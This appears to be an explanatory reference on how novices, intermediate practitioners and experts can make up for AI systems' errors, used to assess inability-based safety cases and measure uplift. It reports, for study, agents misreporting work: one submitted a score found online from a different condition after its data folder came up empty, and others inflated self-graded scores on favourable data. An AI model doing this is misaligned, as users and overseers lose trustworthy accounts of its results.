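# How a user's expertise changes which weaknesses of an AI system they can make up for

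## Why an AI system's failure on its own does not settle whether it helps a person

An AI system that fails at a task on its own may still help a person complete it, because the person can notice and correct its mistakes. How many they can correct depends on what they know. This matters for AI safety because developers have to judge, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The simplest argument for releasing it is that it is too weak to give such help.

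One way to set out such a judgement is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments an AI developer could make in a safety case: the system cannot cause the harm, the developer's safeguards prevent it, the system could cause harm but behaves well, or credible AI advisers vouch for the system.

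An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause, or help cause, a given harm. It needs no assumptions about safeguards or good behaviour. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers at the time largely relied on this argument, openly or implicitly.

### How an inability argument runs

Clymer and colleagues lay out the standard structure. A red team, a group that acts as an adversary, works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nobody restricted the system. For each route, the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails one could not carry out the real task. Testing the real task would be dangerous and sometimes illegal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers in biology therefore often measure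 how much a system helps with similar but harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

The next step is elicitation, in which the team tries hard to get the model to show the capability it has, through prompts, tools or skilled use. Clymer and colleagues want this to include fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of people doing the task. Without good elicitation, a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks that require an AI system to rerun a published study's code and report a result. The model solved 51 per cent of the tasks with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and 95 per cent with another.

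If the model still fails, the developer concludes that the model cannot cause the harm. This conclusion also assumes that fine-tuning brings out whatever capability exists, that the model will not gain the capability after release, and that the red team is roughly as resourceful as real users. Since these assumptions are hard to prove, Clymer and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety, which a developer can establish by showing that the model fails at easier versions of the tasks too.

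The conclusion covers every realistic setting, including many with a user, but the system is often tested without one. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions, and their proxy task for this is the system's accuracy on a set of written questions. A low score shows that the system gives many wrong answers, but a person might have corrected or thrown out some of them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that when evaluators involve people at all, they mostly ask them to judge a model's output and rarely ask them to use the model.

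### Two failures with the same score

Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on harmless tasks, and their logs include two very different failures on the same task, which was to rerun a classification program and report its score. In one run, the input folder was empty because the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist, and an agent built on GPT-5.4 did not repair them. The same model completed the task under two other scaffolds, so it could do the analysis, and a user who knew nothing about machine learning could have pointed it to the right folder. In the other run, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a software fault and computed the correct score, but reached the 45-minute limit before submitting it. The benchmark counts that run as a failure, although a user watching the screen would have seen the correct score.

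These are visible failures, which anyone can see, such as a program that stops or a loop that repeats. A silent error is a wrong output that looks right to a person without the relevant knowledge. GPT-5.4 made one on a task that called for a score from a benchmark on drug data. It computed all four scores that the study's code produces, but reported the one for the "sensitivity" layer of the data instead of the one for the "integration" layer. Nothing crashed, and the number was a real output of the code, so it would look right to someone who does not know what the layers stand for.

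A visible failure can also turn into one the user can't see. When the agent with the broken links found its input folder empty, it searched the web for the study's published results and submitted a score from a different experimental condition. If it had stopped and reported the empty folder, almost any user could have helped. But a user who sees only the final answer has no sign that anything went wrong.

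Visible failures and wrong values are both common. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause. About 30 appear to be visible failures, in which the agent ran out of time, gave up or could not install the software it needed. In about 25 others, the agent produced a wrong value, usually because it had computed the wrong quantity.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found quiet failures on a larger scale. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and asked those papers' authors to review the agents' versions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both versions failed the review, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets and presented weak negative results as findings.

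An outsider might have noticed that the prose was dense and that the papers broke the page limit, but only someone who knows the question could see that the evidence was too thin to answer it. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so their marks are not a neutral measure. But AI review tools had already raised many of the same objections during the work, and the agents had responded by adding caveats. A user without expertise could therefore have learned that something was wrong, though it would have been harder to know what to do about it.

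An AI system can be far from success alone but close to it with a user who supplies the one thing it lacks. A margin of safety may not account for this, because it measures how far the system is from success by itself. A developer can reply that fine-tuning and the margin already allow for helpful users. That is fair for some weaknesses, since training can teach a model to check a file path or to stop giving up halfway.

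### What different users can absorb

A deficit is a weakness that makes an AI system fail at a task, such as getting details wrong, losing track of what it is doing or lacking a physical skill. A person absorbs a deficit by making up for it, so that the person and the system together succeed at a task the system would fail on its own.

Nadgir and colleagues recorded people helping an AI agent in a small study. Five of the paper's authors, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, in 25 sessions with the agent and 25 without. The agent did all the work in 19 of its sessions. In the other six, a person stepped in, sometimes with a small suggestion and once to redirect the agent after a major error. Every session with the agent finished within the three-hour limit, while five of the sessions without it did not, and working without it took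 about twice as long. The researchers had no verified answers to check against, so they measured speed, not correctness. All five participants were trained, so the study also doesn't show what beginners would have caught.

For that comparison it helps to separate three levels of expertise:

- A novice has little or no training in the domain.
- An intermediate practitioner has relevant technical training but could not do the whole task unaided.
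- A domain expert has advanced training or long practice in the task's own field.

A person's level of expertise depends on the task. A data scientist who is an expert at rerunning code may be a novice in the medicine or economics the code is about. Researchers also define the levels differently, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls on evaluators who recruit "novices" to state how they defined the word.

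A novice can probably make up for visible failures but few silent errors. The system's stated confidence does not help much in catching the errors they miss. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents to rate their confidence after each task. The agents passed 93 per cent of the runs but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and no agent's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing.

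Some weaknesses of an AI system remain even when its answers are correct. A chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment, so a person has to supply the physical skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or demonstration and can hardly convey in text. A novice could therefore fail at the laboratory work even if the system answered every written question correctly.

How much of an AI system's failure a person has to make up for also depends on who carries out the steps. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers, while an agent also runs tools and carries out steps itself. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), chatbots often cause harm when users act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.

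With a chatbot, the person handles every step, which gives them a chance to catch each error but also requires them to be able to perform each step. An agent removes much of that requirement and fixes many visible failures without help. In an AI-assisted count of the logs from the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, the agent at least partly resolved 112 of 114 obstacles, but participants themselves listed 30 obstacles and judged that 10 had needed a person. By either count, a person working with a capable agent spends less time on obstacles and more time deciding whether to accept a finished result, which is when silent errors cause harm.

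### Why absorbing more is not the same as gaining more

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they already have, such as a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of the word among leading organisations, including one used at OpenAI that refers to changes between model versions and doesn't involve human performance.

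Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio. If H is how well people perform alone and HAI is how well they perform with the system, then uplift is

U = HAI / H

A value of 1 means the system made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with it, as they might if silent errors misled them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people alone, the system alone, and people with the system. Without the system-alone condition, researchers could not detect absorption. If the system does just as well by itself, the person may only have passed its work along.

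An expert may gain less from an AI system than a novice does, even if the expert can make up for more of its weaknesses. The expert should be able to make up for more because they can see everything the novice sees and more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system alone completes 20 of 100 tasks. Novices complete 5 alone and 30 with the system, and experts complete 70 alone and 85 with it. With the system, experts complete at least 65 tasks that it fails alone, and novices complete at least 10. But the system adds only 15 tasks to the experts' total and 25 to the novices', because the experts could have done most of the tasks they repaired without it. Novices complete 6 times as many tasks with the system as without it, and experts complete about 1.2 times as many.

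Different numbers would change the ranking. On a task so hard that experts also fail alone, nearly all of their success with the system counts as uplift. Intermediate practitioners could gain more than either novices or experts if they achieve little alone but know enough to correct many of the system's errors. For a novice who could never have done the task alone, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny.

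Anyone assessing an inability argument has to determine which of the system's weaknesses novices, intermediate practitioners and domain experts can each make up for, and how much uplift each group gets as a result. They also have to decide which group the argument should assume as the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with existing expertise more efficient or enable novices. The choice of user depends partly on what each group can make up for, because the results of a test with novices apply to other users only if people with more training would not have made up for much more.

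## A simple model of how a person repairs an AI system's errors

To make up for an AI system's error, a person has to notice it and then correct it, and noticing it doesn't guarantee a correction. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31 per cent of all the runs a problem was flagged, but no response removed the error. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the logs often contained evidence that a human reader could have used. Whether a particular reader would have recognised it depends on the kind of error.

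### What each kind of deficit asks of a person

Researchers often sort agent failures by where they arise. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, separates failures of reasoning, control flow (such as looping or stopping too early) and action. This helps engineers fix the agent. Sorting failures by what the repair requires is more useful for working out which users can make up for a deficit.

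| Deficit | What the person must notice | What they must know | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The work has crashed, stopped or started to repeat | Roughly what should have happened | Supply what is missing, or change the approach |
| Lost track of a long task | The system has dropped a goal or an unfinished job | The plan | Remind the system, or go back to where it went astray |
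| Silent error of detail | One value or setting is wrong in a normal-looking output | The right value, or the range it should fall in | Correct it and redo whatever depended on it |
| Wrongly framed problem | The system is solving a different problem | What the task really requires | Restate the problem and discard much of the work |
| False report of success | The claimed result is missing or doesn't match the records | What evidence a real success would leave | Check the result itself, then fix the hidden failure |
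| Missing tacit or physical skill | The hands-on work is going wrong although the instructions are right | How the work looks and feels when it goes well | Do the work in person, or practise until they can |
| Weak judgement in novel work | The plan is unpromising or the evidence too thin | What the field has tried and what would count as proof | Choose a better direction or a stricter test |

Noticing a visible failure is easier than repairing it. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found that coding agents often get stuck in loops because their reasoning is flawed. Restarting an agent could therefore lead it back into the same loop. When one AI agent reviewed another's work in the study, the two resolved 22.2 per cent of the issues that earlier agents had failed to resolve. A human partner would likewise have to understand why the agent is stuck.

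Users often need no training in a subject to help an AI system that has lost track of something it had to do. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests AI systems as long-running personal assistants. In one run for a food business, the agent noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but its contact was unavailable. By day 15 it could have asked again, with a week left before the deadline, but it never did. One reminder would probably have been enough. In nearly a fifth of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent had restricted itself in ways the task did not require, and a user who knew the task could have told it so in a sentence.

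Other cases where an agent loses track of its task are harder to diagnose. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone watching could have seen that nothing was happening, but would have had to read back through the log to find out why.

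To catch a silent error, a person needs some idea of what the right output looks like. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) followed one scientist who directed a team of AI agents through three experiments, and recorded who introduced, caught and fixed each error. In one case the lead agent had confirmed that measurements could be as little as 0.01 mm apart, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still sat on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then corrected the code. The scientist made only one fix in all three experiments. With agents this capable, an expert may contribute mainly by noticing that something is wrong, because the agents can do most of the repair. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The study covered one scientist at one instrument,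 so other teams may divide the work differently.

A wrongly framed problem is harder to repair because starting again doesn't help. In 56 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if restarted from an earlier saved state. The user can also cause the wrong framing. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's vague description of a device when they could have checked it with a tool, and users who don't correct an agent's wrong assumption. Novices are probably more likely to give vague descriptions and leave wrong assumptions uncorrected, since they have less to compare the assumptions with.

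False reports of success can come from the model or from the software around it. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which agents inflated their scores when they graded their own results, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. A careful novice can check whether a file exists or whether the log contains the claimed result, but judging whether a test was fair takes more knowledge.

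When the system lacks tacit or physical skill, a person without practice may not know that a step has gone wrong until the end. Judgement in novel work is hard to delegate to the system. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist produced less than 1 per cent of the text but made just over half of the decisions on ideas that came from somebody else. Where nobody yet knows the right answer, even an expert can only judge whether the evidence is good enough.

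### Putting numbers on absorption and uplift

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented inputs throughout. It treats a task as a chain of steps. The AI system tries each step first, and the person then checks it. Four probabilities describe each step:

- *a* is the chance that the system gets the step right.
- *d* is the chance that the person detects an error if there is one.
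- *r* is the chance that the person repairs an error they have detected, whether by hand or by getting the system to redo the step.
- *f* is the chance that the person wrongly overrides a correct step.

A step can succeed in two ways. Either the system gets it right and the person leaves it alone, or the system gets it wrong and the person detects and repairs the error. Adding the two gives

P(step succeeds) = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

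The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is the product of the steps.

Evaluators already reason in a similar way, though usually without writing the numbers down. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a typical capability evaluation as estimating the chance that a model can do each task and combining the estimates into an overall figure. They argue that a breakdown into probabilities can help people reason about the risk that an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, even though current numbers would very likely be miscalibrated. Similarly, the formula here shows how the parts interact, but it cannot predict any real success rate.

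Suppose a task has five steps, and the system gets each of the first three right 90 per cent of the time, the fourth 50 per cent and the fifth 30 per cent. Alone, it completes the task 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11 per cent of the time. Now suppose a person repairs some of its errors and never overrides a correct step, so *f* is zero. A novice detects 30 per cent of errors and repairs 30 per cent of those, so *dr* is 0.09. An intermediate practitioner detects 60 per cent and repairs half of those, so *dr* is 0.30. A domain expert detects 90 per cent and repairs 80 per cent of those, so *dr* is 0.72. With the expert's help, the fifth step succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.80.

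| User | *dr* | Person alone | Person with system | Gain over system alone | Gain over person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.09 | 1% | 15% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Intermediate practitioner | 0.30 | 8% | 27% | 16 points | 19 points |
| Domain expert | 0.72 | 50% | 63% | 53 points | 13 points |

The gain over the system alone measures absorption, and the gain over the person alone measures uplift. Both use unrounded success rates. The expert again has the highest absorption and the lowest uplift, but the intermediate practitioner now has the highest uplift in percentage points. As a ratio, uplift is still highest for the novice, at about 15, compared with 3.3 for the intermediate practitioner and 1.3 for the expert. If experts could complete the task unaided only 30 per cent of the time, their uplift would be about 33 percentage points, more than anyone else's.

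The hardest case for an inability argument is a system that can't do one of the steps at all. If its success rate on the fifth step is zero, perhaps because that step requires manual work, the system alone fails every time, however often evaluators test it. But a novice using the same system succeeds 4 per cent of the time, an intermediate practitioner 16 per cent and an expert 57 per cent.

### When a person makes the result worse

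A person can also spoil a step that the system got right, which is called harmful overriding (*f* in the formula). If the novice in the example overrides one correct step in ten, the pair's success rate falls from 15 to 9 per cent, below the system's 11 per cent alone. The pair does better than the system alone only if the novice overrides fewer than about 6 per cent of correct steps.

On any single step, a person helps only if (1 − a)dr is greater than af. When the system is right 90 per cent of the time, a novice does more harm than good by overriding more than 1 per cent of its correct answers. When it is right 30 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 21 per cent. A novice's interventions are therefore most likely to do damage on the steps the system does best. If an expert overrides one correct step in ten, the pair succeeds 43 per cent of the time, which is less than the expert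 managed alone. That figure is pessimistic, because the formula assumes that an overridden step always fails, while an expert might replace a correct step with another that works.

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people under-rely on an AI system when they reject correct advice and over-rely on it when they accept incorrect advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calculates how often people accept correct advice that conflicts with their first answer, and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. The first rate corresponds roughly to 1 − f, and the second corresponds more loosely to *dr*. Neither match is exact because participants in such experiments start with their own answer, which a novice facing a hard task may not have.

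A person and an AI system working together sometimes do worse than the AI system alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a decision task in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The original researchers suspected that people who were worse at the task were also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

The pattern holds on average across a much larger set of experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. This comparison is stricter than the model's, because the human was the better of the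 two in some experiments. People also gained much more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, which fits the expert's small uplift in the example. The paper describes that last analysis as exploratory, and the results varied widely between experiments.

Experts can also misjudge how much to rely on an AI system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

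One counterexample is a question-answering game described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, while teams of people and AI systems got 81.7 per cent. Always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have scored about 75 per cent. The final answer differed from both AI answers in only 7.7 per cent of cases, so people mostly chose between the two. A person may be able to recognise the better of two answers without being able to produce either, so *f* could be low and *dr* quite high even for someone with little knowledge.

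### How far the assumptions hold

The example gives each person a single value of *dr* for all kinds of deficit, which is probably its least realistic feature. A novice might repair half of all visible failures and no silent ones. If the three easy steps fail visibly and the two hard ones silently, the novice and the system together succeed 13 per cent of the time, barely better than the system alone. If the reverse is true, they succeed 36 per cent of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the hard steps fail visibly or silently, as well as how often they fail.

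A person may also have the same blind spots as the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. An expert may catch 90 per cent of a junior colleague's errors but a much smaller share of the errors made by a system that learned from the same textbooks as the expert.

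Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a related problem with human operators, who are more likely to fail at one action after failing at the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce a widely used method for this to a single rule:

P(second failure | first failure) = c + (1 − c)k

Here *k* is the chance of failing the second action if the two are independent, and *c* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The same rule can describe a person who checks an AI system's work. The expert in the example fails to repair 28 per cent of errors, so *k* is 0.28. If *c* is 0.5, the method's value for "high" dependence, the expert would fail to repair 64 per cent of them, and the pair's success rate would drop from 63 to 31 per cent. Nobody documented a technical basis for the method's original values. Yang and Park's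 estimates of *c*, from student operators on a simulator, range from about 0.2 to 1, but each is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more or less likely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a similar assumption for AI agents working alone. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long a human would need, then an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it rises.

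*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't settle this. Suppose an agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. It fails the nearly impossible tasks early, so those still going later are mostly easy, and the risk of failure appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent. If an agent's successes cluster in this way, multiplying its average success rates understates how often it completes a whole chain.

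Errors also carry over from one step to the next. In the runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through, and its symptom appeared two-thirds of the run's length later. The model assumes that the person checks each step as it happens. Someone who looks only at the end may have to redo most of the work, so their real chance of repair is lower than *r*.

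Retries, by contrast, improve the chance of success. If a novice and the system could make three independent attempts at the example task, their chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 15 to 38 per cent. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that repeating an attempt unchanged often gives the same result, so the real benefit is probably smaller unless the person changes something. The person also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is difficult if the failures are silent. Physical work doesn't always allow another attempt. Luthra and colleagues note that a measurement can alter a sample irreversibly and that access to the instrument may be scarce.

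In the model, the system tries every step first, but a sensible user would do the steps they are better at themselves. If each person's unaided success rate is the same on all five steps, and they know which steps to keep, the uplift becomes about 15 points for the novice, 24 for the intermediate practitioner and 20 for the expert. The intermediate practitioner still gains the most, but the expert now gains more than the novice. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs that divided the work also tended to do better, but those experiments differed in other ways too.

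Finally, the model leaves out learning. In the X-ray experiments, the time needed to set up the agents fell from 52 minutes in the first session to 35 in the second and 16 in the third. Some of the early time was spent building a connection that later sessions could reuse, so it's unclear how much the scientist learned. After months of working with a system, a novice might repair as many errors as an intermediate practitioner, which would raise the pair's success rate in the example from 15 to 27 per cent. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that people may become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs, in which case *d* would fall as the remaining errors became rarer.

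## Experiments on whether novices and experts notice wrong AI answers

The detection and repair rates in the model above are invented. Uplift trials rarely provide real rates because they seldom record which errors people caught during the task. Experiments in medicine, programming and software analysis come closer to measuring these rates because the researchers knew which AI answers were wrong, and some planted the errors themselves.

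These experiments also show that a user can go wrong before the system does, because someone without training may not know what information it needs. So a user can fail by leaving out that information, by not recognising a wrong answer, or by recognising it but being unable to fix it.

### Leaving out what the system needs

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

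When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. People without a chatbot had about 1.8 times the odds of naming one compared with chatbot users. The two groups of people chose the right course of action about equally often.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations on average. Roughly 26 percentage points of the gap therefore arose because the chatbot never gave the user a correct answer, and at least 34 points because the user left a correct suggestion out of the final answer.

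Incomplete descriptions explain part of the 26 points. Users began with incomplete information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described the same symptoms in very similar words and got opposite advice.

The model assumes that *a*, the chance that the system gets a step right, is the same for every user. But leaving out information lowers *a*, so a novice may never get the *a* that an evaluator measures by asking a complete, well-organised question. Tests of a system alone can therefore overstate the help it gives novices, even though they can understate the help it gives experts.

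Simulated users don't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues had an AI model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. The model's scores on each scenario didn't predict real people's scores either.

People can also leave it to the system to work out what the problem is. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), novices taking an AI-assisted exam often entered the questions almost word for word, despite instructions not to. The researchers assumed that novices didn't know how to break the problem down. Copying works when somebody has already written a good question, but people planning their own projects have to write the question themselves.

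### Failing to recognise a wrong answer

Many participants in the medical trial were shown a right answer but didn't pick it. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so users did only slightly better than they would have by picking suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, a check that takes no medical training.

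People with some training benefit more from correct suggestions. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* found that AI suggestions raised trainees' accuracy in diagnosing brain tumours from 48.0 to 58.8 per cent. When a correct answer anywhere in a trainee's top three diagnoses counted, accuracy rose from 62.5 to 81.1 per cent, about the same as qualified radiologists achieved without AI. The larger gain on the top-three measure suggests that trainees often adopted the correct diagnosis but could not identify it as the most likely one.

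Qualified physicians still accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

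The physicians with the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. They were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

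The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

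| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Estimated accuracy on the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is this reference's estimate, which weights the other two columns by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists matched that, and the others would have done better by copying every suggestion.

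Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. Because the gap appears only on the system's errors, an evaluator who tested people with a mostly correct system could easily conclude that expertise doesn't matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

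The share of wrong suggestions that people overcame is a rough estimate of *dr*, the chance of detecting and repairing an error. For the very experienced radiologists it was about 0.46, well below the 0.72 assumed for the expert in the five-step example. If *dr* were 0.46 in that example, the expert and the system together would succeed 38 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent, and the expert would do better alone, at 50 per cent. The 0.46 estimate comes from quick ratings of single images, so experts who can investigate a suspicious result may do better. All the participants were radiologists, so even the least experienced weren't novices.

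Other AI models can also help users detect errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of three AI models' judgements. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A novice could get the same kind of warning, but the physicians in this trial had some idea what to do after one.

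Experts may also fail to benefit from correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

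Reverse engineering is working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts in reverse engineering. The novices averaged two years of experience and the experts six, so many of the novices were closer to what this reference calls intermediate practitioners.

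Each participant analysed two small programs, one with AI help and one without, and wrote up how each worked and where it was weak. The researchers marked each write-up from 0 to 8 and divided the mark by the minutes spent. AI help raised the novices' rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98 per cent before rounding, but barely changed the experts' rate. With AI, the novices' rate no longer differed significantly from the experts'.

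This measure rewards speed as well as understanding. Across all sessions, with and without AI, novices averaged about 3.1 marks out of 8 and experts 4.8. Novices also varied widely, making up five of the ten participants with the highest rates when using AI and nine of the ten with the lowest. An inability argument based on the average novice would not account for the five with the highest rates.

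The ten best users stood out in when and where they asked for help. They made about half as many requests per function (a self-contained piece of code) as the worst users, and nine of the ten made all their requests the first time they looked at a function. Previous experience of using language models for this work made no detectable difference.

The AI errors in this experiment were the models' own mistakes, not planted ones. Three AI users reported a security flaw that a model had invented, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. Of the 96 write-ups, 20 contained a misunderstanding, 10 from sessions with AI and 10 from sessions without it. AI help therefore didn't make misunderstandings more common, but it did introduce a new kind, based on flaws that a model had invented.

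The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. The researchers could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the top human group on either program. A novice using one of these three models would have much less to correct on programs of this size.

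A person may still have work to do on larger programs. The strongest models read widely across a program and rarely went back, which requires holding a lot of code at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent, depending on the type, were too large for a model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments).

### Catching errors in an agent's finished work

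An agent hands over finished work, so the person has to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They often felt confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem, and others misread evidence of it. A careful person therefore still has to know which test would reveal the error and what its result means.

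Better displays may not make reviewers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people reviewed the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

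*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compares eight experts and 12 novices who used AI on a data task. The experts scored 51 per cent on questions about their own work, more than twice the novices' average. Four of seven experts could explain which features of the data their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But three of the eight experts and five of the 12 novices could not say whether the data recorded attrition.

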